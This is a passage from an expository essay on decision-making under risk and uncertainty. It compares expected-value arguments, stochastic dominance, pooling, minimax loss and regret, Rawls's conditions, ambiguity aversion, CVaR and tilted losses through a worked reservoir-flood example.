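Zhao's official needs far fewer repetitions. With the same risk function, she prefers to gamble if she will face the disease at least eight times, because each gamble saves 100 more people on average than playing safe, which is large relative to its standard deviation of 500. Whether a lifetime of decisions is long enough therefore depends heavily on the size of the expected advantage relative to the spread. If two options have the same expected value, someone with this risk function will prefer the safer one no matter how often she repeats the choice.

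### When one decision outweighs the rest

Zhao requires the series to be well-behaved to exclude cases in which the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others. His example is an ordinary person who must choose between a 50% chance of saving a million lives and a certainty of saving 400,000. That one choice will determine almost the whole result, whatever she decides elsewhere, so if she prefers to play safe in it, she may also prefer a lifetime of playing safe.

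*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* meets the same limit. Besides the version with identical choices, the blog post offers one for a series of different choices, using the central limit theorem, by which the total of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. This requires something like Lindeberg's condition. Let $X_i$ be the result of decision $i$, with mean $\mu_i$, and let $s_n^2$ be the sum of the variances of the first $n$ results. The condition is that, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

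$$\frac1{s_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[(X_i-\mu_i)^2\,\mathbf 1\{|X_i-\mu_i|>\varepsilon s_n\}\big]\to0,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ keeps only those deviations that are large beside the spread of the total. In the limit, such deviations must contribute a vanishing share of the variance.

A high-stakes decision often violates the assumption that no decision has vastly larger stakes than all the rest. The post's author thinks this assumption isn't too unrealistic, and that may be right for most decisions. But suppose the operator makes a thousand other independent decisions, each with a standard deviation of 1 million. If she chooses Trim, the storm alone contributes about 71% of the variance of her total loss, and she still has about a 1% chance of finishing hundreds of millions worse off than she expected.

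With $r(p)=p^2$, she would choose Halve if she considered the storm alone. If she also considered her other risks, she would choose Trim only if their combined standard deviation were above about 230 million, assuming they follow a bell curve. That would take about 2,100 independent decisions with a standard deviation of 5 million each, or about 53,000 with 1 million each.

Wilkinson shows that for any fixed number of later gambles, even a billion, a choice can have stakes high enough that a moderately risk-averse person will still play safe. His examples of rare, momentous decisions include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new breeds of wheat.

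The end of life is another exception if people don't choose resolutely. A sophisticated chooser has to judge her last decision on its own, and so does someone who makes what Wilkinson calls a self-predictive choice, treating her own future acts as uncertain events. An elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune may therefore reasonably avoid a risk she would have taken at thirty.

Thoma thinks agreement about small stakes is enough to show that risk-weighted theory offers no real alternative. Wilkinson replies that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantianism just because the two agree about most everyday decisions. He seems right for someone choosing a plan for the reservoir, since agreement about pump replacements doesn't help her if the theories disagree about the storm.

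### Uncertainty in the background

Other risks can support averaging in another way, without any assumption about a person's degree of risk aversion. The argument relies on stochastic dominance, which made Risky better than Safe once the distant planet was counted. In symbols, $A$ dominates $B$ if

$$P(A\ge x)\ge P(B\ge x)\ \text{for all } x,$$

with a strict inequality for some $x$.

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) illustrates stochastic dominance with two tickets on a fair coin toss. One pays $1 for heads, the other pays $2 for tails, and both otherwise pay nothing. The tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, because both give a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2. Hardly any decision theorist defends choosing a dominated option, and both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory forbid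 it.

Trim doesn't dominate Halve because, although Trim is more likely to keep the loss below 10 million, Halve is more likely to keep it below 100 million. But the operator may care about a larger total, of which the storm loss is only one part. Tarsney shows that if the operator is uncertain enough about the rest of that total, and the rest is independent of the storm and of her choice, the option with the higher expected value can become dominant.

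To see why, suppose that a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or lose one, and that the number of lives saved by everything else is very uncertain. Let $x$ be any level that the total might reach. If the gamble succeeds, it raises the total to at least $x$ whenever the rest falls short by up to two lives. If it fails, it lowers the total below $x$ whenever the rest would have exceeded $x$ by less than one life. If the probabilities for the rest change only slightly over a range of three lives, a shortfall of up to two is nearly twice as likely as an excess of less than one, so the gamble makes the total more likely to reach any given level.

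For the gamble to dominate, the background probabilities must not fall faster than exponentially at the extremes, and the background must be wide relative to the stakes. A normal distribution's tails fall faster than exponentially, so however wide it is, the gamble makes some very bad totals more likely. Tarsney's sufficient condition is that the ratio of the gamble's expected upside to its expected downside is larger than the largest factor by which the background density changes over a distance equal to the range of possible results.

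Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, some independent background risk makes it stochastically dominant. In their example, a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10 dominates doing nothing if a person's other risks have a standard deviation of $3,525, with a 99% chance of coming from a normal distribution and a 1% chance of including larger shocks. They consider such risks plausible for someone with an uncertain job or house price.

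The operator's other risks must vary much more widely for Trim to dominate Halve. Trim's expected upside over Halve is 6.93 million and its expected downside is 4.45 million. If her other risks follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, Trim dominates only when the standard deviation of those risks exceeds about 900 million. A national treasury might have risks on that scale, but a district water company with an income of 40 million doesn't.

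Dominance also leaves people more freedom when a choice depends on a small chance of a very large outcome. Tarsney considers a Laplace background that lies within 500 lives of its centre with 95% probability, and a gamble with a 50% chance of costing one life. If the gamble also has a chance $p$ of saving two lives, its expected value is positive when $p$ is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when $p$ is above about 25.2%. If the possible saving is 2,000 lives instead, the expected value is positive when $p$ is above 0.025%, but the gamble dominates only when $p$ is above about 0.3%.

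The gap is far larger for disasters. Consider an option with a 50% chance of saving one life and a chance $p$ of causing 2,000 deaths. Its expected value is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.025%. Against the same background, it dominates doing nothing only when $p$ is below about two in a hundred million. When $p$ is between those figures, someone guided by dominance alone may refuse the option.

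Tarsney thinks that people who care about the total value in the world face very wide background uncertainty, because they don't know how much value the world already contains. He admits that it initially seems implausible for such uncertainty to affect what a person must do. The operator can also deny that the total is what matters. If she thinks gains elsewhere can't offset her obligation to prevent losses in her town, she need not prefer one option just because its total dominates the other's.

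Pomatto and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a person prices every gamble, values a guaranteed dollar at a dollar, never prices a gamble below one it dominates, and prices two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate prices. Then her prices must be expected values. Jacob, whose risk function was $p^2$, violates the rule about sums, since what he will pay for a bet depends on his other risks.

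But their proof uses gambles whose losses have no upper limit. If losses do have an upper limit, exponential utility also meets all the conditions. The operator with disutility $e^{L/500}$ can therefore evaluate the storm separately from her other independent risks and still choose Halve.

### Pooling with other decision makers

One person may not live long enough to face enough comparable risks, but many people together do. Zhao therefore offers a second version of his argument, based on rule consequentialism, in which a person should follow the rule that would give the most preferable lottery if everyone followed it. If each disease agency plays safe because it considers only its own case, they all like the combined result less than if every agency had gambled.

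Pooling can change the choice for the reservoirs. A ministry that adds up all losses and has the risk function $p^2$ would choose Halve for a single dam, but it would prefer Trim for every dam if it managed more than about ninety with independent storms. One storm's stakes no longer dominate the total, because the stakes of every other storm are just as large.

An operator might object that she can't control what the others do. Zhao answers that if she departs from a rule everybody would endorse, she claims an exception for herself that she can't justify. This is a good reply if all the operators care about the total, but if each cares mainly about her own town, they may not endorse the rule. If every operator chooses Trim, each town still has a 1% chance of losing 500 million, unless the towns agree to share their losses. An operator who chooses Halve could accept every other operator doing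 the same, so she isn't claiming an exception for herself.

Pooling also fails if the losses occur together. If one storm strikes every reservoir in a region, a hundred dams lose a hundred times as much as one, and a ministry with $r(p)=p^2$ prefers Halve however many dams it manages. Zhao makes the same point about Samuelson's bet. If a single toss decides a hundred bets, the only possible results are winning $20,000 and losing $10,000, and nobody who refuses one bet would accept that.

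Partial correlation limits pooling too. If each loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair of losses has correlation $c$, the variance of the average over $n$ reservoirs is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-c}{n}+c\right).$$

Adding reservoirs shrinks only the part of the variance of the average loss that is divided by $n$. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average loss under Trim never falls below about 22 million per reservoir, compared with 49 million for a single reservoir.

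A loss that affects a whole civilisation is the extreme case, because nobody is left outside to share it. It can also prevent future decisions whose results might have offset it. *The Isolation Assumption of Expected Utility Maximization*, a short forum essay, gives the example of 10,000 islanders with a deadly disease. Drug A has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while Drug B is certain to save 4,999. Drug A saves one more person on average. But the example also assumes that the survival of the islanders' culture would be worth another million lives, through their descendants and discoveries, which gives Drug B a value of 1,004,999 and Drug A an expected value of 505,000.

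The essay presents this as a warning against applying expected utility to a choice in isolation. Its example counts against treating the choice as one of a long series in which later successes make up for earlier failures. The blog post's argument assumes that a person's earlier choices don't affect which decisions she faces later, but if Drug A fails, the islanders have no later decisions. The example is compatible with averaging itself, because the average favours Drug B once it includes the lost future.

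## Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

All the objectives so far need probabilities. An operator without probabilities she trusts can still compare her plans by how badly each could turn out. She can measure this by worst-case loss or by worst-case regret, which lead to different plans for the reservoir.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first criterion from 1939 onwards. Under minimax loss, she finds the largest loss that each plan could bring and chooses the plan for which it is smallest:

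$$\min_a\max_s L(a,s).$$

Writers who work with gains call the same rule maximin. Savage proposed the second criterion in 1951. A plan's regret in a storm is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan in that storm, and under minimax regret she makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_a\max_s\Big[L(a,s)-\min_b L(b,s)\Big].$$

Regret here means a difference between two losses, not an emotion. In the reservoir example, the lowest possible losses are 0 in a calm storm, 8 million in a severe one and 30 million in an extreme one.

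| Plan | Largest loss | Regret, calm | Regret, severe | Regret, extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1000 | 0 | 12 | 970 | 970 |
| Trim | 500 | 5 | 0 | 470 | 470 |
| Halve | 55 | 12 | 7 | 25 | 25 |
| Empty | 30 | 30 | 22 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax loss selects Empty and minimax regret selects Halve. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, which agree only in special cases, such as when the best achievable result is the same in every state.

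### The least favourable prior

Neither formula contains a probability, but Wald found a close link between minimax loss and averaging. Suppose there are finitely many plans and states, and the operator may also choose between plans at random, with whatever odds she likes. Write $\delta$ for such a randomised choice and $\pi$ for a set of probabilities for the states. Then

$$\min_\delta\max_\pi EL(\delta;\pi)=\max_\pi\min_\delta EL(\delta;\pi).$$

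The left side is the minimax loss. The right side is the expected loss of the best choice under the probabilities that make that loss as high as possible. Statisticians call these probabilities the least favourable prior, and a minimax choice also minimises expected loss under them.

In the reservoir example, with the probability of a severe storm held at 9%, Empty has the lowest expected loss once the probability of an extreme storm is above about 41%. That expected loss is 30 million, and no other probabilities could make the lowest expected loss higher, because Empty never costs more than 30 million. An operator who uses minimax loss therefore acts as if an extreme storm had at least a 41% chance, when the record suggests about 1%.

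The same theorem applies to regret. The least favourable prior then gives an extreme storm a probability of about 42% and a calm one 58%, and Halve and Empty have the same expected regret under it. If the operator uses a weighted coin to choose Halve with probability 0.7 and Empty with probability 0.3, her largest expected regret falls from 25 million to about 17.4 million. But this figure is an average over coin tosses, and she will toss the coin only once. If it lands on Empty and the storm is calm, her regret is 30 million. If she distrusts averages over storms because she faces only one storm, she has the same reason to distrust an average over tosses.

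Without randomisation, the option with the smallest worst-case loss may not minimise expected loss under any probabilities for the states. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with three options and three states. The first option has losses of 4, 3 and 3 across the states, the second has 0, 5 and 2, and the third has 5, 0 and 0. The first has the smallest maximum loss, but a fair coin toss between the other two has expected losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower in every state. So whatever the probabilities, at least one of the other two options has a lower expected loss than the first.

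The link holds without a coin toss if the options form a continuous range and the costs curve the right way. *Solving Minimax Problems with Bilinear Objectives with ADMM* (Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a company dividing a marketing budget among channels when it knows only a region that probably contains their true response rates. The division with the best worst case is also the best division for the set of rates in that region that is worst for it.

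The least favourable prior becomes realistic when an opponent controls the state and wants the operator's loss to be as large as possible. For example, a saboteur upstream might be able to cause a flood of any size after seeing how full the reservoir is. He would cause an extreme flood under Keep, Trim or Halve, so the operator would lose 1000, 500 or 55 million, but she could lose only 30 million under Empty. Minimising expected loss would also lead her to choose Empty, because she could predict what he would do. This reasoning requires his aims to be closely opposed to hers. A thief who wants to steal the water would not waste it on a flood. People who attack computer systems, including those hired to make a model fail, often have such opposed aims, but a storm doesn't respond to the operator's plan.

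### Rawls's three conditions

Manski reports that Wald thought minimax loss generally reasonable when a prior doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. This reason doesn't assume an opponent, but a lack of probabilities doesn't by itself show why a decision should be judged only by its loss in the worst state.

The philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They choose once, and the choice binds them and their descendants. Rawls agreed that maximin is not a good guide to most decisions under uncertainty, but he thought that three conditions make it reasonable:

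1. The person has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she could gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls himself discussed a counterexample to maximin. Suppose one option yields either 0 or $n$, and another yields $1/n$ or 1 in the same two states. Maximin always selects the second option, because $1/n$ is more than 0. When $n$ is a million, this means giving up a possible million to secure a millionth. The second condition fails here.

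The economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight there. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin she should take the New York job. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let such an unlikely event determine her choice, and added that a person who followed the principle consistently could never cross a street.

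Anderson and Zachary describe minimax loss as an extreme form of risk aversion. To see how extreme it is in the reservoir example, suppose the operator's disutility for a loss of $L$ million is $e^{kL}$. As $k$ grows, the largest loss outweighs all the others, provided its probability isn't zero. If the probability of an extreme storm is 1%, she chooses Empty only when $k$ is above about 0.18. At that threshold, she would pay about 475 million to remove a 1% chance of losing 500 million.

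Rawls wrote that the people in his thought experiment needn't be unusually averse to risk, since their caution comes from their situation. Harsanyi's traveller is in a different situation. Airlines have long accident records, so she has a good estimate of the probability of a crash, and she cares a great deal about the better job, so only the third of Rawls's conditions holds. Harsanyi's example therefore refutes maximin as a general rule, but not Rawls's claim about when to use it.

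Harsanyi also argued that maximin gives sensible advice only where it roughly agrees with expected utility. Suppose a safe option secures a certain minimum. A risky one improves on it by $g$ units of utility if things go well, and falls short of it by $B$ if they go badly. Someone who maximises expected utility refuses the risk when the probability of the bad outcome is above

$$\frac{g}{g+B}.$$

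Rawls's second condition makes $g$ small and his third makes $B$ large. If $B$ is a thousand times $g$, she should refuse whenever the probability is above about 0.1%, and his first condition means she can't be confident that it is lower. The three conditions therefore also give a believer in expected utility a good reason to play safe. This strengthens Rawls's argument in the cases he had in mind, but it also suggests that maximin is a convenient approximation to expected utility there rather than a rival principle.

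Rawls's conditions support only part of what minimax loss recommends for the reservoir. They give the district water company, which has an income of 40 million a year, a strong reason to avoid Keep and Trim, but hardly any to prefer Empty to Halve. The company could hardly accept a loss of 500 or 1000 million, but it could recover from Halve's worst loss of 55 million. It would also care that Empty costs 18 million more than Halve in a calm storm, which is nearly half a year's income. And although a record of a hundred storms, one of them extreme, can't establish a precise probability of an extreme storm, it does rule out 41%.

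### A limited precautionary principle

The same conditions appear in debates about environmental policy. According to the precautionary principle, governments should act against some threats before the science is settled. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Critics object that stronger versions of the principle forbid almost everything, including the precautions themselves, because almost any policy might have a terrible result.

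In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered them by limiting the principle to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions and in which the outcomes are realistic. Without the requirement of realism, the colleague who told the operator that releasing water might cause a loss of 2 trillion could determine her plan just by making that claim. Gardiner thought that climate change might well meet the conditions. Whether it does depends largely on the second condition, because people for whom cheap energy is a way out of poverty would have to give up something they care about a great deal.

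The word "realistic" does let probabilities back in to some extent, since nobody can dismiss the colleague's story without judging it very improbable. But judging that a threat is credible takes much less knowledge than estimating its probability. Gardiner's principle is useful when people can judge credibility but can't estimate probability, as is common. It helps less when experts disagree about whether the threat is credible at all.

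### Which states are on the list

Since neither criterion weights the states by probability, adding one unlikely state can change the choice. Suppose the operator adds a fourth state, in which the storm is calm but an earthquake then does 1200 million of damage elsewhere in the district, whichever plan she chose. In that state the four plans lose 1200, 1205, 1212 and 1230 million. Minimax loss now selects Keep, which it previously ranked last, because Keep loses slightly less than the other plans in the new worst case.

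Anderson and Zachary describe the same difficulty in energy planning. A planner deciding how much electricity generation to build may consider a future in which many homes use hydrogen for heating. The cost of the hydrogen network does not depend on her decision, but it could determine which future is the worst and therefore which option she picks.

Regret avoids this problem, because a cost common to all the plans cancels out. The earthquake column has the same regrets as the calm one, so minimax regret still selects Halve. Anderson and Zachary tested the two criteria on tables with three options and two equally likely states, in which every cost was a random number between 0 and 1. Minimax loss led to an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret to 0.329. Choosing the lowest expected cost each time would give 0.325, so minimax regret comes close without using the probabilities. But the test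 judges both criteria by average cost, a standard that someone who cares only about the worst case wouldn't accept.

Minimax loss also compares plans only by their losses in their worst states. If Halve's loss in an extreme storm were 31 million instead of 55 million, Halve would lose 1 million more than Empty in that storm and 15 or 18 million less in any other. Minimax loss would still select Empty, although Halve's largest regret would fall to 12 million.

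But regret depends on the list too. The severity of an "extreme" storm depends partly on where the engineers who wrote the table set the cutoff. If they had picked a slightly larger storm, in which Halve lost 65 million and Empty still lost 30 million, Halve's largest regret would be 35 million and the choice would change to Empty. At a storm probability of 1%, the same revision adds only 0.1 million to Halve's expected loss.

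Listing more scenarios doesn't necessarily help. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a decision consists of choosing $n$ quantities from a continuous range, and the costs or regrets meet a convexity condition, at most $n+1$ of the scenarios determine the minimax choice. If the operator could release any amount of water, she would be choosing one quantity, so at most two storms would determine the amount even if she had listed fifty. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

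People who use these criteria can reply that expected loss also depends on a list of states, and that any list covers only what Manski calls "known unknowns". They can also argue that a public body choosing between rival firms benefits from a fixed procedure that nobody can accuse of favouritism. Both points are fair, but adding a very improbable state usually changes an expected loss little, unless the loss in that state is enormous. A planner who uses a worst-case criterion has to be much more careful about which states she lists.

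### Which plans are on the menu

Minimax regret also has a problem, because a plan's largest regret, unlike its largest loss, depends on which other plans are available. Suppose an engineer proposes a fifth plan, Breach, which destroys part of the dam before the storm. It costs the operator 60 million in a calm or severe storm but nothing in an extreme storm, after which we assume the government would have paid for a new dam anyway. The table shows how this and other changes to the set of plans affect each plan's largest regret.

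| Plans on the menu | Keep | Trim | Halve | Empty | New plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 970 | 470 | 25 | 30 | | Halve |
| Halve and Empty only | | | 25 | 18 | | Empty |
| The four and Breach | 1000 | 500 | 55 | 30 | 60 | Empty |
| The four and Jackpot | 970 | 975 | 982 | 1000 | 992 | Keep |

Adding Breach to the available plans changes the minimax regret choice from Halve to Empty, even though nobody using that rule would choose Breach and the losses from Halve and Empty stay the same. Breach lowers the best achievable loss in an extreme storm from 30 million to 0, which adds 30 million to the regret of every other plan in that storm.

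Halve's win on the original menu also depends on plans that the operator rejects. When she compares the plans two at a time, Empty beats each of the other three. Empty loses to Halve on the original menu only because Keep, which has zero loss in a calm storm, increases Empty's regret in that case.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that a reasonable criterion shouldn't let an unwanted option affect the choice among the others. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret finds three of her four moves equally good. If she loses one of those three, she no longer finds the other two equally good.

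The dependence also allows manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some state, someone can always invent a new option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. Jackpot, in the last row of the table, is built this way. It earns 970 million in a calm storm and loses 1000 million in any other, and adding it makes Keep the choice. No engineer would find Jackpot credible, but smaller distortions are easier to hide. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. In an example with three possible projects, Anderson and Zachary show that whether the planner builds one project can depend on whether another is available, even if she doesn't choose that other project. A firm could therefore gain from proposing a project that it never expects to build.

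Changing how the planner combines the regrets won't solve this. Suppose a third option becomes cheaper in one state, which raises the regrets of the first two in that state by the same amount. If such changes must never reverse her preference between the first two, only the differences between their regrets can matter. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, she must then be minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. A regret criterion that isn't an average therefore depends to some extent on the menu.

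Some defenders of minimax regret require only that a new option not change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good. Minimax regret satisfies this condition, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a similar one among its axioms for one version of the criterion. Breach is the best plan in an extreme storm, so under this condition adding it can change the choice among the other plans.

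Manski replies more directly to Chernoff that breaking an axiom matters only if it leads to worse results. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some, because such an option's largest regret would be no greater and the selection would not be unique. So the operator never wastes money in a way she could have foreseen. But whoever draws up the menu may still steer her from Halve to Empty, even though she learns nothing from Breach about how those two plans differ. Manski's reply is more convincing when the menu is fixed, as it is for a doctor with two approved treatments.

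### Choosing treatments from incomplete evidence

Minimax regret has its strongest support in treatment choice, mainly because minimax loss does so badly there. Suppose a standard treatment is known to cure 50% of patients, and a new one might cure any proportion. A doctor who always uses the standard treatment gets a 50% cure rate. If she would switch to the new treatment after some trial results, her average cure rate would be below 50% in some possible state where the new treatment is worse and the trial could mislead her. Under minimax loss, she should therefore keep the standard treatment even if the new one has cured a thousand patients out of a thousand. Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" for this reason.

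Minimax regret does use the trial. Manski reports that in common settings with balanced trials, it nearly coincides with choosing the treatment that did better on average in the trial, a form of as-if optimisation. He values it because a small maximum regret means the doctor's procedure is close to the best possible in every state.

A trial of any size may also leave the cure rates uncertain, for instance because many patients drop out. Suppose the evidence shows only that treatment A cures between 40% and 50% of patients, and B between 35% and 80%. Maximin selects A because it has the higher lower bound. Minimax regret selects B because A's cure rate could be as much as 40 percentage points below B's, while B's could be at most 15 points below A's.

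A planner who treats a whole population can do better by dividing it. Manski shows that minimax regret gives B to a fraction

$$\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)}$$

of the patients, where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper bounds on each cure rate. Here the fraction is about 73%, and the largest regret falls from 15 points to about 11. The planner makes some mistakes whatever the truth is, but avoids making the same mistake with everybody. Each patient still receives only one treatment, so this protection belongs to the planner. The criterion still averages over patients before it looks for the worst case.

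In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) study decisions based on evidence that is both noisy and incomplete. In their main example, a government is considering a policy that other countries have tried. It has an estimate of the policy's effect in each of those countries, with normally distributed errors, and assumes that the policy has similar effects in countries with similar characteristics. The evidence is incomplete because even perfect estimates from abroad might not show whether the policy would help at home.

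Their first result is that no rule for using the estimates, however strange, is dominated by another, so the government can't narrow its options by discarding dominated rules. Their second result confirms Savage's complaint, since under maximin the government keeps its present policy whatever the estimates are.

Minimax regret does not always give a unique rule. The most similar country provides the best evidence, but the effect at home may differ from the effect there. If the possible difference is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, there is essentially one minimax-regret rule, which adopts the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If the possible difference is larger, there are infinitely many such rules, and none is a simple cutoff of this kind. For some estimates, the rules constructed for this case give the policy to only part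 of the population or use a lottery to decide whether to adopt it.

These rules can also disagree. In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, when the estimated effect in the most similar country is 20, one rule gives the policy to everybody and another gives it to about 92% of people. They recommend the rule that randomises least often, since governments may be reluctant to expose only some of their citizens to a new policy. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it relies on a preference about lotteries that isn't part of minimax regret. If the government must make a single choice for the whole country, it can follow the second rule only by holding a lottery with a 92% chance of adopting the policy. The rule's low maximum regret is then an average over many such lotteries, although the government would hold only one.

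## Sets of probabilities and averages over the worst cases

Some objectives use what the operator knows about probabilities without requiring exact values. Let $p$ be the probability of an extreme storm, with the probability of a severe storm fixed at 9% and the remainder assigned to a calm one. From a hundred storms, she can't tell whether $p$ is between about 0.7% and 1.5%, where Trim has the lowest expected loss, but she can tell that it is far below 41%, where Empty starts to have the lowest. Choosing by expected loss therefore requires a more precise value of $p$ than she has, and choosing by minimax loss makes no use of what she does know.

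### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg used an urn to illustrate how people react to ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
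| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", each time picking the bet whose chance they know. No single probability assignment fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite. Buchak's risk function can't explain both choices either, since anyone who thinks red more probable than black must also think "red or yellow" more probable than "black or yellow".

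In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows these choices. The decision maker has a set $\mathcal{C}$ of probability distributions that she treats as possible, works out each option's expected loss under every one of them, and judges the option by the largest:

$$\min_a\max_{P\in\mathcal{C}}EL(a;P).$$

Stated in gains, this is maxmin expected utility. If the set includes every possible mixture of balls, black's lowest chance of winning is 0 and red's is 1/3, so she bets on red. The lowest chance is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so she bets on "black or yellow". She makes the same choices even if she is sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls.

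Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that weaken independence. Someone who is indifferent between betting on black and on yellow may prefer to let a coin toss choose the colour, because she then has a one-third chance of winning whatever the mixture of the two colours. Their axioms allow this preference, while expected utility theory requires her to be indifferent between the coin toss and either bet.

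Suppose the operator thinks that $p$ could be anything from 0.5% to 3%. The largest expected losses are 31.8 million for Keep, 20.1 million for Trim, 13.6 million for Halve and 30 million for Empty, so she chooses Halve. The first three plans get worse as $p$ rises, so all of these figures are for a $p$ of 3%, and the lower limit doesn't affect the choice.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule adds a safety margin for uncertainty about $p$, whereas the Bayesian method does not.

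### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases under a single probability distribution. According to Royset, measures of this kind began in finance as a way to calculate the reserves banks and insurers need, and CVaR is also called superquantile, expected shortfall and average value-at-risk.

For the reservoir, the worst 5% of cases consist of the extreme storm, which takes up 1%, and enough of the severe storm to fill the other 4%. Trim's CVaR is therefore

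$$\frac{0.01\times500+0.04\times8}{0.05}=106.4.$$

| Plan | All cases | Worst 50% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 11.8 | 23.6 | 216 | 1000 |
| Trim | 10.22 | 15.4 | 106.4 | 500 |
| Halve | 12.7 | 13.4 | 23 | 55 |
| Empty | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first column is expected loss and the last, in this example, is the worst case. Halve is the best plan for any fraction between about 2.7% and 65%, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether to look at the worst 5% or the worst 20%.

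There is an equivalent formula that makes CVaR easier to minimise,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L)=\min_v\Big\{v+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-v,0)\big]\Big\},$$

in which the best $v$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. For Trim and the worst 5%, it is 8 million.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that CVaR is also a worst-case expected loss. The worst case is taken over every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than $1/\tau$, which is 20 for the worst 5%. The worst of these for Trim raises the probability of the extreme storm from 1% to 20% and gives the remaining 80% to the severe storm. Trim's expected loss is then 0.20 × 500 + 0.80 × 8 = 106.4, the same as its CVaR.

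CVaR is also a special case of Buchak's formula, with a risk function that is zero up to $1-\tau$ and then rises linearly to 1. Two operators can therefore rank the plans identically for different reasons. One may be certain of her probabilities and care only about bad outcomes, while the other counts every million equally but fears that any of her probabilities may be up to twenty times too low. An observer who sees only the choice of Halve can't tell which of them made it. A longer record, however, gives only the second operator a reason to become less cautious.

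### Distributions near an estimate

Both rules are forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define as minimising the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$\min_a\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(a)].$$

The criterion is expected loss if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the operator's estimate, and minimax loss if it contains every distribution. Most of the effort goes into choosing a set between these extremes, such as all distributions within some distance of the estimate.

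A softer method keeps every distribution but charges for its distance from the estimate $P$. The usual measure is relative entropy, $D(Q\|P)=\sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$, which is zero when the two agree. With a price of $1/t$ per unit, the worst case has a simple form that Li and colleagues call the tilted loss:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac1t D(Q\|P)\Big\}=\frac1t\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{tL}\big].$$

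The $Q$ that achieves this maximum is the exponential tilt, as *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) explains. The tilt multiplies each state's probability by $e^{tL}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The tilted loss rises with $t$ and, according to *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024), approaches the plain average as $t$ goes to zero.

With $t=0.002$ per million, the tilted losses are 32.7 million for Keep, 13.7 million for Trim, 12.7 million for Halve and 30 million for Empty. The tilt raises the probability of an extreme storm to 6.9% under Keep, 2.6% under Trim and 1.1% under Halve, so the worst-case distribution depends on how much would be lost under each plan. Halve remains the best plan for any $t$ between about 0.0016 and 0.18.

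An operator with the disutility $e^{L/500}$ already makes exactly these choices. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, call the tilted loss entropic risk and describe it as the certain loss that such a person finds as bad as the gamble. Here, too, an operator could use the formula either because her dislike of losses grows more than proportionally with their size or because she distrusts her probabilities.

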